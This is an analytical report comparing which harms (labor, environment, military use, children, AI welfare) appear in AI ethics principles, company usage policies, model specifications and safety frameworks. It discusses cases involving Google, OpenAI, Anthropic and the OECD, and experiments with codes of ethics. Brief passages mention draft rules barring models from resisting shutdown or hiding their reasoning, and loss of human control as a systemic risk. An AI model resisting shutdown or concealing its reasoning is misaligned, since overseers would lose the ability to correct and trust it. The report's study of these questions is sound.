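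The environment became more prominent while the red lines were disappearing. The December draft discussed it under "do no harm", with a footnote on computing power and the inhumane treatment of people in mineral mines. It also mentioned the environment briefly in a requirement on safety, but none of its ten requirements for trustworthy AI focused on it. The final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), has seven requirements, including "societal and environmental well-being". Members who couldn't agree to forbid a single use of AI agreed on this requirement, which doesn't take any product off the market.

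In an op-ed excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines lukewarm and deliberately vague, but also the best in the world on the subject.

Some of the red lines later became law. In June 2019 the same expert group recommended exploring binding rules for its critical concerns, and the EU AI Act eventually banned some kinds of social scoring and facial recognition. The Act excludes military systems, so it doesn't ban autonomous weapons, which had also been a red line.

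### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used Google's AI to analyze drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a post by the privacy campaign group EPIC, describes the company's AI principles as a response to the outcry. The principles included four "applications we will not pursue".

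The pledge allowed some military work from the start. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote at the time that the company would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, found the four exclusions in an archived copy of Google's principles from January 30, 2025. Google had removed them by February 4. The table combines Tiku and De Vynck's list with the wording quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons* and Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025).

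| Excluded from 2018 | Treatment from February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause "overall harm" | No longer excluded |
| Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people | No longer excluded |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No longer excluded |
| Uses that contravene international law and human rights | Google will use oversight, due diligence and feedback to "align with" principles of international law and human rights |

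Google explained the change in a blog post by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They wrote that the technology had evolved since 2018, according to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025). They also cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" (quoted in Computer Weekly).

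This is a reasonable argument for helping democratic governments with defense, but it doesn't explain why Google dropped the surveillance pledge. That pledge only ruled out surveillance that violated accepted norms, and a democracy guided by "respect for human rights", in the post's phrase, shouldn't need such surveillance. Changes in the technology could justify redefining a weapon, but they are a weak reason to have no weapons clause at all.

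Critics suspected a political or commercial motive. *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), an AFP report published by Fortune, emphasized that the change came only weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The timing is suggestive, but Google already had reasons to want defense work. In 2022 it became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

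The values of Google's leaders don't seem to have changed enough to explain why the company dropped its pledge. Pichai was chief executive both when Google made it and when Google dropped it. Hassabis had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons, but it was narrower than Google's, so he could have kept to it while defending the new principles. Still, the market and the political climate had changed far more than the company's leaders had.

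### OpenAI's military ban

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy, which sets rules for its customers, prohibited activities with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the new version prohibited customers from harming themselves or others. It kept the development and use of weapons as an example but dropped the ban on military use.

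OpenAI gave two reasons. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, said that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, and that "Don't harm others" was broad but relevant in many contexts. Felix wouldn't say whether that principle ruled out all military use. In a later email, Felix said OpenAI also wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

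The second reason confirms much of what critics suspected. Palazzolo argued in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the narrower rule could open a lucrative defense market, since armed forces could still use OpenAI's models to interpret data or write software. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the new rule seemed to allow support for military operations as long as it didn't involve weapons, narrowly defined. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written about the risks of military use with OpenAI researchers, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to legality.

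OpenAI's best defense is a spokesperson's statement, quoted by Army Technology, that the company was already working with DARPA to secure open-source software and that it wasn't clear whether the old ban on "military" use allowed this. Protecting software that hospitals and power companies rely on is very different from warfare, so the old wording needed clarifying. But OpenAI could have added an exception for defensive cybersecurity and kept the rest of the ban.

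The old ban may not have restricted much in practice. The Intercept asked OpenAI in 2023 whether it would enforce the rule, and the company would not say. Custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform suggested that American military staff were already using ChatGPT for paperwork. Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) reports that news of OpenAI's software work for the Pentagon came out about a week after the change. OpenAI says the DARPA work had already begun, so at least some of the business came before the new wording.

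In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company, to defend against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In February 2026 it published terms for the use of its models on classified military networks. The terms mention autonomous weapons again, but bar the models from independently directing them only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can therefore loosen part of the limit by changing its own policy.

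None of this would appear in a count of principle documents, because the *OpenAI Charter*, the company's entry in Hagendorff's table, already had no tick for military use.

### The OECD's addition of the environment

Like the EU expert group, the OECD's members gave the environment more prominence when they revised their AI principles. The 2019 principle on benefits to people and the planet ended with the aims of "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being". In May 2024 the members added "environmental sustainability" to these aims, citing growing concern about it.

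The 2019 text already included "protecting natural environments" as an example of what AI should do, so the revision made an existing concern more prominent. In both versions, the passage is about using AI to benefit the environment and doesn't mention the energy and water that AI consumes. A government could therefore endorse the new phrase without asking anything of the companies that build data centers.

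This suggests another explanation, that the members agreed to the change because it required almost nothing of them. The OECD normally makes decisions by consensus, so any member could have objected. Both explanations could be true, since rising concern could have put the subject on the agenda and weak wording could have made it acceptable to every member. Evidence that a member tried and failed to add a stronger clause, for example on energy use, would favor the second.

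### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was already working with the Pentagon when the two came into conflict. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The limits Anthropic wanted were much narrower than OpenAI's old ban, because they left Anthropic free to help armed forces with most of their work.

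In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why the company refused to drop the limits. He argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon held that it should be able to use the models for any lawful purpose, and that a supplier shouldn't decide how armed forces operate.

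The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger military systems. The company challenged the decision in two courts, which explained the government's conduct very differently:

- In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.
- On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

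On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

Keeping limits that a major customer rejects is better evidence of commitment than publishing them, even if the motives are mixed. Anthropic may have held firm partly to protect its reputation for safety, which helps it attract staff and customers. But a company that only wanted easy publicity would probably have preferred a vague promise that the Pentagon could also accept.

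### What company ethics staff report

Public disputes reveal little about harms that employees raise and managers quietly drop. Two interview studies examine the people whose job is to raise them. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with "ethics owners", its term for Silicon Valley employees who are responsible for ethics across a company. The paper describes three assumptions that limit their work: that talented engineers can be trusted to handle ethical problems, that these problems have technical solutions, and that a company can only be as ethical as its market allows.

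Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers who were trying to build ethics into products. They struggled to get attention when everyone else was focused on the next launch. Their companies rewarded progress on metrics, and ethical improvements were hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations also cut them off from colleagues whose help they needed. Workers who raised problems could put their careers at risk, especially if they were from marginalized groups.

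These obstacles would affect some harms more than others. A launch checklist can include a test for biased outputs, but someone responsible for a product's ethics may have no standing to object to the wages a labeling supplier pays or to a sale to an army. The need for metrics doesn't explain the neglect of energy use, though, because energy is easier to measure than fairness.

Both studies relied on people who work on ethics, who may see more obstruction than a product manager would. The studies are also mainly about products, and neither directly shows why a particular harm is missing from a company's published principles.

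### Comparing the cases

Journalists and researchers noticed most of these five cases because they were controversial, so the cases aren't a representative sample. None of them is mainly about labor or children. If a company removes a line about data workers' pay before anyone outside sees the draft, no public dispute exists to study. Much of the evidence also comes from participants with something to defend, including Metzinger, Smuha and the companies.

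| Case | Who could block the wording | What firm wording would have cost | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU red lines | A large enough group of members | Little at first, but lawmakers might have copied the bans | Industry members opposed them |
| Google | Its executives | Weapons and surveillance contracts | Employees wanted limits in 2018; critics suspect political pressure in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Its executives | Some defense work | The Pentagon was interested in its models |
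| OECD | Any member government | Almost nothing | Concern about the environment had grown |
| Anthropic | Its executives | Pentagon business | The government opposed the limits |

What a clause would have required of people explains these cases better than the power to block wording, which doesn't explain much on its own. The EU group and the OECD both worked by consensus, yet the EU group weakened its text on weapons and the OECD strengthened its text on the environment. The EU group also made the environment more prominent, under the same rules and with the same members.

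Financial cost does not always determine what a company does, either. Google gave up Project Maven in 2018, and Anthropic kept its limits when the Pentagon threatened its business. Google's employees had made it hard for the company to continue, because it needed their work and some of them were prepared to leave. Anthropic's leaders seem to have accepted the financial cost themselves. A company's incentives therefore depend on what its staff and founders will tolerate as well as on its sales, and these incentives can change even when the same people write the principles.

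Governments pushed in different directions depending on their role. They added a harm when negotiating principles at the OECD, but the Pentagon tried to remove limits when it was buying AI. As a customer, the Pentagon had far more influence over Anthropic's business than a non-binding recommendation could have. Other customers, including the businesses and individuals who provide much of the AI companies' revenue, barely appear in any of the accounts.

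## Which harms company rules and model specifications name

The rules that AI companies write for their customers and models name children and weapons far more consistently than general principle documents do. They contain little about work and almost nothing about the environment, two gaps they share with the principles. Companies also have whole documents on catastrophic risk, which the early principles rarely covered.

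### What each document governs

If a warehouse operator wants a chatbot to rank its staff and pick 50 to dismiss, four kinds of company document could be relevant.

| Document | What it governs | Effect on the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| AI principles | The AI company, by its own promise | A promise of fairness that no outsider can enforce |
| Usage policy | Customers, by contract | A person may have to review each dismissal |
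| Frontier safety framework | The AI company's decisions about developing and releasing its most capable models | None, because dismissals are not a severe risk of the kind it covers |
| Model specification | The model's answers and actions | The model may help, refuse or raise a concern |

A company can close the account of a customer who breaks its usage policy, but a model specification works through training, which is a less certain way to enforce rules. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec that its models did not yet fully reflect it.

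OpenAI's Model Spec gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule, and only OpenAI can change a "system" rule. The next two levels contain rules that developers can change and rules that users can change. The lowest level contains guidelines, which even an implied request can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. The Model Spec therefore protects much more strongly against a harm named in a root rule than against one named in a guideline, although a content analysis would normally count each as one mention.

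### A reading of four company texts

The table scores four texts from OpenAI and Anthropic on the four harm domains. A 0 means the text names no harm in the domain, a 1 means it names one in passing or within a broader rule, and a 2 means it has a rule or passage devoted to the domain. General phrases such as "serious harm" don't count. Bans on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons don't count as military use, because in these texts they are aimed mainly at terrorists and other private users. The scores come from a single reading made for this comparison, and no second coder checked them.

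| Text | Labor | Environment | Military use | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | 1: "forced labor" | 0 | 1: "war crimes" | 2: "child abuse", plus principles for teenagers |
| Anthropic's constitution | 0 | 1: "including in the natural world" | 1: "societal, military, or economic control" | 2: a ban on child sexual abuse material, plus advice on users who seem to be minors |
| OpenAI's usage policies | 1: "employment" | 0 | 2: "national security or intelligence purposes" | 2: "Keep minors safe" |
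| Anthropic's usage policy | 1: "resume screening" | 0 | 2: a section on weapons | 2: a section on children's safety |

The Model Spec row covers only the Spec's principles for teenagers and its "red lines", which apply wherever OpenAI deploys its models. OpenAI reorganized the Spec in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged. The table uses the January 2026 version of the constitution, OpenAI's usage policies from October 2025 and Anthropic's from September 2025.

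Children receive all eight possible points, military use six, labor three and the environment one. Children rank far higher here than in general principle documents, which rarely mention them. The environment is still near the bottom.

The points for **labor** come from different issues than in the principle documents, which mostly discussed job loss. OpenAI's usage policies require human review when customers automate high-stakes decisions about employment, and they restrict software that infers people's emotions at work. Anthropic's policy requires extra safeguards for hiring tools. These rules protect some of the people whom employers use AI to judge, but neither company forbids customers to replace their staff with AI. This is unsurprising, since automating work is much of what both companies sell.

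Anthropic's constitution discusses AI replacing employees, but as a danger to democracy. It argues that seizing power illegitimately has always taken "many human hands", including those of soldiers and officials who could refuse, and that AI could make their help unnecessary. A more generous reader might give this a 1 for labor, but it gets a 0 here because it aims to protect the public, not the workers.

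The constitution's one point for the environment comes from a brief request that Claude respect what it inherits and cannot replace. This would give an AI agent a reason to hesitate before draining a wetland, but the passage doesn't mention energy, water or emissions.

The usage policies are stricter than the specifications on **military use**. Both policies restrict work on weapons. OpenAI's also requires customers to get the company's approval for national security uses, but this is a procedure rather than a limit. OpenAI's weapons clause has changed over time, and a government contract can have different terms from the public policy.

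The table leaves out Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft for the company's own models that no model has yet been trained on. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the code runs to 37 pages, centers on human control and is meant to guide development from 2027. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that it bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. THE Journal (September 2026), in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. These clauses all address the danger that people lose control of AI.

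Microsoft is also asking for feedback on the draft (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). If a union or an environmental group proposes a clause during the consultation, researchers can compare the draft with the revised text to see whether Microsoft adopted it.

### The October 2026 reorganization of the Model Spec

OpenAI now organizes the Model Spec around five values: following what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

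Some of the new wording could cover many harms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes "care" as including attention to the circumstances of the people a model's work affects. Those people include a warehouse worker on a dismissal list and a family living next to a data center. But this is a general promise, like those that let principle documents cover particular harms without naming them, and a model can identify a user's instruction much more easily than an unnamed bystander's interest.

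Mowshowitz noticed two changes in OpenAI's levels of authority. OpenAI's description of what root rules are for now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private information or breaking the law. This gives more prominence to privacy, which was already one of the most common headings in principle documents. OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Such a rule is one of the few parts of a specification that could cover environmental damage without naming it. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus thought the move changes little in practice, given what users could already do.

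### Published comparisons of company policies

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (2024), usually called AIR 2024, compared policies on a larger scale, drawing on 16 company policies and eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. The team extracted every risk the policies named, merged duplicates and grouped the resulting 314 categories under 45 headings, then grouped those under 16 broader headings and finally under four. The lead author, Yi Zeng of Virginia Tech, is not the Zeng who compared principle documents in 2018.

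This method suits the question better than a fixed list does, because the headings grew out of the policies. Three of the four domains got headings among the 45:

- two headings cover children, one on sexual abuse and one on other abuse and endangerment;
- "military and warfare" has its own heading, separate from weapons;
- "disempowering workers" covers workers' rights, job quality, surveillance and disruption of the labor force.

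None of the 45 headings in AIR 2024 is devoted to the environment. The wording under "disempowering workers" closely follows the US executive order on AI of October 2023, which suggests that this heading came from a government rather than the companies. AIR 2024 therefore supports the pattern in the table of scores, where children and weapons are well covered, labor is covered less well, and the environment is missing. The two results are not fully independent, because the policies the team used included earlier versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

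Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the usage policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. The number and type of restrictions varied widely between developers, so a customer who switches models may find that the new supplier allows a use the old one prohibited. Klyman also found that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use and rarely disclose how they enforce their policies. Two policies that each include a clause on children can therefore protect children to very different degrees.

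Both studies date from 2024 and cover policies that companies have since rewritten. They also treat usage policies as lists of topics. Neither can show which restrictions a company would give up for a large customer.

### Whether companies copied the gaps

Company rules can inherit gaps from AI principle documents by copying them. Anthropic's first constitution, published in May 2023, is the best available test of this because the company listed its sources: the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service, the rules DeepMind wrote for its chatbot Sparrow, a set of principles meant to reflect non-Western perspectives, and Anthropic's own research. None of these is a typical AI principle document, so Anthropic did not inherit its gaps directly from that literature.

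Anthropic's constitution left a gap by borrowing selectively from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The constitution was a list of instructions for choosing between two possible answers, for example by preferring the one that most opposes torture and slavery. Anthropic marked each instruction taken from the Declaration with the number of its source article, and none of the numbers is higher than 20. These instructions don't mention children or any labor issue except slavery, although the Declaration covers fair pay and trade unions in Article 23, limits on working hours in Article 24, and children's right to special care in Article 25.

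An innocent explanation is that the declaration's first 20 articles mostly concern freedoms that a chatbot's words could violate, such as privacy and equal treatment. It is harder to see how one answer to a typical question would respect the right to paid holidays more than another. But this explanation depends on what a chatbot could do in 2023. An AI agent that draws up shift schedules can directly affect people's working hours.

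Anthropic replaced the list in January 2026 with a long explanation of the character and judgment it wants Claude to have. Anthropic says it wrote the document primarily for Claude. The newer text borrows fewer sentences, so copying is a weaker explanation for what it leaves out.

Copying could matter more in the future. OpenAI has put the Model Spec in the public domain to encourage wide use, so a small developer can adopt it for free. Any harm OpenAI leaves out would also be missing from the copies. A researcher counting specifications might then mistake one company's decision for an industry consensus.

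### Shared authors and incentives

The companies that wrote principles also wrote the later rules, so they could have omitted the same harms for the same reasons, including to protect themselves. In 2025, OpenAI listed three goals for the Model Spec, and one was to maintain its "license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". This goal would lead the company to name harms that critics can trace to a particular answer, such as defamation or advice on suicide, rather than harms like water depletion, which nobody can trace to a single conversation.

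Anthropic's constitution also asks Claude to weigh legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's own conduct could cause the company, but otherwise to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany praises the constitution as a contribution to transparency but says it generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users, which is a little too strong given that limit. Both companies' texts do explicitly list a company's exposure to lawsuits as a consideration, but not the wages of data workers.

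Klyman found more direct evidence of commercial motives. Some developers use their policies to stop competitors from using their models. These restrictions protect the developer's market position and are unrelated to the harms that principle documents describe.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Roughly half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The change of authors clearly affected which concerns the text named. But the participants were thinking about how a chatbot should answer, so the exercise was unlikely to produce a principle on mining or data centers, whoever took part.

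### Harms outside a model's control

A specification governs what a model does. By the time the model answers its first user, people have already labeled its data and power plants have generated the electricity for its training. Instructing the model to consider labor or energy use would change nothing for those workers or the climate. OpenAI made the general point in 2025 that model behavior alone cannot mitigate every risk from AI.

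This accounts for some of the low scores but not all of them.

| Harm | Could the model's conduct affect it? | Do the four texts name it? |
|---|---|---|
| Low pay for data labelers | No, for work already done | No |
| Energy used in training | No | No |
| Energy used in answering and acting | Slightly, if an agent avoids wasteful computation | No |
| Surveillance of workers | Yes, if an employer asks for help with it | In part |
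| Illegal dumping of waste | Yes, if someone asks how to hide it | Only through general rules on obeying the law |
| Legal but severe pollution | Yes, if someone asks for help planning it | No |

Only the first two rows fall entirely outside a specification's scope. In the other rows, a user could ask for help and the model could respond in different ways, as it can when asked for help with a weapon.

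OpenAI (2026) published a public policy agenda in June with sections on youth safety, on "workforce and economic transition" and on "AI infrastructure and energy". The agenda suggests that OpenAI does not consider jobs and energy unimportant, although it leaves most of these subjects out of its instructions to models. The difference between the documents fits the idea that each has its own scope. It also resembles the earlier pattern in which companies mentioned job loss but looked to public institutions for the remedy.

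OpenAI has a principled argument for keeping broad social goals out of the Spec. In a March 2026 explanation, it wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it doesn't want models to pursue that goal on their own. If models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's idea of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone who uses them. For example, a rule requiring the model to protect the climate might lead it to refuse to help an oil company find new deposits, which is legal work that many governments support.

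This is a good argument against letting a model make up its own climate policy. It is a less convincing reason to name no environmental harm at all, because OpenAI already makes similar moral choices. Its red lines rule out helping with mass surveillance, which some governments consider legal and necessary. OpenAI could also name a narrow environmental harm, such as helping someone conceal toxic waste, without requiring the model to judge the oil industry.

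Scope doesn't justify omitting severe pollution from usage policies either, because these policies already prohibit long lists of legal activities. OpenAI's, for example, prohibits real-money gambling. A company could add severe pollution to its list in one line.

Anthropic's approach makes its omissions harder to interpret. In its outline of the constitution, Anthropic says it wants Claude to use nuanced reasoning when weighing the values at stake in avoiding harm, with only a short list of hard constraints, or things it must never do. Claude is supposed to notice unlisted harms for itself. Leaving a harm out of a text that relies on judgment is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than leaving it out of a list of rules, though critics have less to quote when Claude judges badly.

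### The reversal on catastrophic risk

Few early principle documents dealt seriously with catastrophic risk, but leading developers have since written entire documents about it. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to publishing such frameworks.

These documents rarely cover labor, the environment, military use or children, and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows why. OpenAI tracks a capability under the framework only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (people couldn't already cause it as easily with older tools), and either instantaneous or irremediable. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

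Job loss could meet the condition on severity. If AI cost four million people jobs that paid $50,000 a year, they would lose:

4,000,000 × $50,000 = $200 billion a year

But people would lose those jobs over months or years, and governments could do something about it, so the harm is neither instantaneous nor irremediable. Data center emissions may be irreversible, but power plants caused the same harm long before modern AI, so the emissions are hardly "net new". These conditions are reasonable for a plan meant to catch sudden disasters, but they also allow a very thorough framework to omit labor and the environment, the two domains that company rules cover worst.

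European negotiators made a similar choice when they wrote the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act. In March 2025, the third draft moved several risks to an appendix of voluntary measures. These risks included violations of fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the European Commission, argued that the code must not abandon fundamental rights and protections for children.

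The final code largely kept the change. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, it identifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and the manipulation of people's behavior and opinions. The code thus dropped existing harms to children from its main risks but kept loss of control, which principle documents had treated as speculative. Other European laws still prohibit child sexual abuse material, but the change removed a reason for developers to assess the risk before releasing a model.

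Several things could explain the growing attention to catastrophic risk. Models became far more capable, which made warnings from 2017 seem less far-fetched. Some companies had cared about the subject from the start, including OpenAI, whose 2018 charter was mostly about it. Governments also asked companies for frameworks. The change is hard to explain by cynicism alone, because a framework commits a company to tests and delays that it could have avoided by staying silent. Critics might reply that attention to future disasters distracts from present harms, and they could cite the history of the EU code as an example.

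The reversal also weakens the idea that a gap in early principles predicts a gap in later rules. Hardly any drafter raised the subject in 2018, but within about six years it had its own class of documents.

### Provisions for minors and the lawsuits

OpenAI's rules already prohibited child sexual abuse material before anyone sued the company over a child's death. The February 2025 Model Spec, which OpenAI presented as widening the range of topics its models could discuss, still prohibited sexual content involving minors without exception. The newer provisions on how a model should treat teenage users came during a run of lawsuits and official action.

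| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Anthropic's revised policy lets other organizations offer products based on Claude to minors if they add safeguards |
| October 2024 | A mother sues Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over the death of her 14-year-old son |
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sue OpenAI |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls, and the US Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry into companion chatbots |
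| October 2025 | OpenAI publishes usage policies with a section on minors, and California adopts a law on companion chatbots |
| December 2025 | OpenAI adds principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec |
| October 2026 | Eight state attorneys general sue OpenAI, alleging that it misrepresented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children |

OpenAI added the teen principles less than four months after the Raine family sued, but didn't present them as a response to the lawsuit. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes them as informed by expert guidance and grounded in developmental science. The lawsuit could still have prompted OpenAI to add the principles when it did, even if expert guidance shaped their content.

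The timing alone can't isolate the effect of the lawsuit, because the California law and the federal inquiry came in the same few months and either would have given OpenAI a reason to act. Anthropic's provision came before the first of these lawsuits, so litigation isn't necessary for a company to name children. But that provision set conditions for business customers, while OpenAI's went much further into how a chatbot should behave with a distressed teenager, which was the subject of the Raine case. The most recent suit in the table, reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), came too late to have caused the provisions, but it suggests that naming a harm doesn't protect a company from being sued over it.

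Under the principles, ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage support from people offline, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and be clear about what they can expect. The principles also cover dependence on a chatbot, which general principle documents almost never did. But OpenAI applies the same principles to everyone from 13 to 17, so they barely distinguish a 13-year-old from someone about to leave school.

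*OpenAI's Under-18 Principles*, GuardML's commentary for developers, cites reports from the Raine case that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages about self-harm without interrupting the conversation. If that is right, the company's software detected the danger, but no rule triggered a response. GuardML adds that OpenAI published no test results for the teen principles when it released them.

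Company rules now cover children better than workers or the environment, and legal responsibility is a plausible reason. A grieving family that sues can identify the product, the conversation and the company. Someone who loses a job to automation usually can't sue the company that made the software, and a town short of water would have to sue over a data center instead of a chatbot. If this explanation is right and courts begin to hold AI developers responsible for harm to workers, clauses about work should appear in the developers' rules soon afterward.

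### AI welfare

AI welfare means the interests that AI systems might have, now or in the future. Public documents almost never name it, as the mapping of American laws and policies showed.

Anthropic is the exception, because its 2026 constitution treats Claude's moral status as a serious open question. Fortune (2026) called this an unusual public stance for a technology company and said it set Anthropic further apart from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also noted that Anthropic already had a team studying model welfare. The constitution describes steps such as interviewing models before retirement and keeping the weights of retired models (the numbers that make up a trained model).

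In October 2026 Anthropic extended the idea to its customers. A new rule, in force since November 12, prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, according to *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (Business Standard, October 2026). The rule applies only in extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AI systems are not conscious and don't suffer, so a company's rules on this subject seem to depend heavily on what its leaders believe.

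Its writers' own convictions explain Anthropic's rule better than copying or legal pressure does, since there was almost nothing to copy and no court would hear a case brought by a model. It also helped that the ban costs little, because it affects very few customers. Keeping old weights and interviewing retired models costs more, but probably still far less than guaranteeing decent pay throughout a supply chain. The constitution describes what Anthropic will do for a model when it retires, but has no comparable passage on the people who rate the model's answers.

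## Experiments on whether naming a harm changes behavior

Naming a harm in an AI model's written rules can change how the model responds, but the main experiments don't show that models handle a domain worse because their rules omit it. The evidence that written rules change people's behavior is weaker still. In the best-known test, showing software developers a code of ethics did not detectably change their decisions.

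### Developers and a code of ethics

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer, then gave them 11 dilemmas on subjects such as collecting user data, honesty to customers and reporting wrongdoing. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

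The researchers told a random half of the participants that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the other half only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers didn't differ significantly on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals.

One dilemma resembled Volkswagen's Dieselgate scandal, in which software made cars pollute less whenever it detected an official test. The published response counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics were willing to write test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't.

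The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If about half of the professionals choose each action, the two groups must differ by roughly 19 percentage points for the result to be significant on a standard test. For the students, the difference must be about 25 points, and correcting for 11 separate tests raises both thresholds. On the dilemma about reporting wrongdoing, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first action, compared with 59% of the others. That 12-point difference could be chance or a useful effect that the study couldn't detect.

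The design also limits what we can conclude about naming harms. Both groups were told that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal, not with saying nothing about ethics. A list of harms may help mainly by making people notice problems they would otherwise miss, such as the pay of the people who label their data. The experiment couldn't measure that effect because each dilemma described the problem to the participants. It also recorded what people said they would do, without a deadline or a manager who wanted the product released.

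Nineteen students mentioned Dieselgate when the researchers asked about related news, and none of them had chosen to write the test-evading software. The other students were significantly more willing to write it. The researchers suggest that familiar examples might influence developers more than codes of ethics do. But they didn't randomly assign students to learn about Dieselgate, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

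McNamara and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and others that found no significant effect. Hagendorff and *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) both brought the ACM result into the debate about AI guidelines. That result is easy to overinterpret, because it concerns one general code for computing professionals, and failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none. Little research has followed. *Codes of ethics in IT* (2025), which again presented students and professionals with dilemmas, still described the effectiveness of such codes as underexplored.

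### How a written principle enters training

A principle can affect a model more directly than it affects a developer, because training software can apply it to many thousands of answers. Anthropic's method, called Constitutional AI, does this in two ways. A model can criticize and rewrite its own answers according to a principle, after which the company trains it on the rewritten versions. A model can also rank answers. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, describe the ranking method in five steps:

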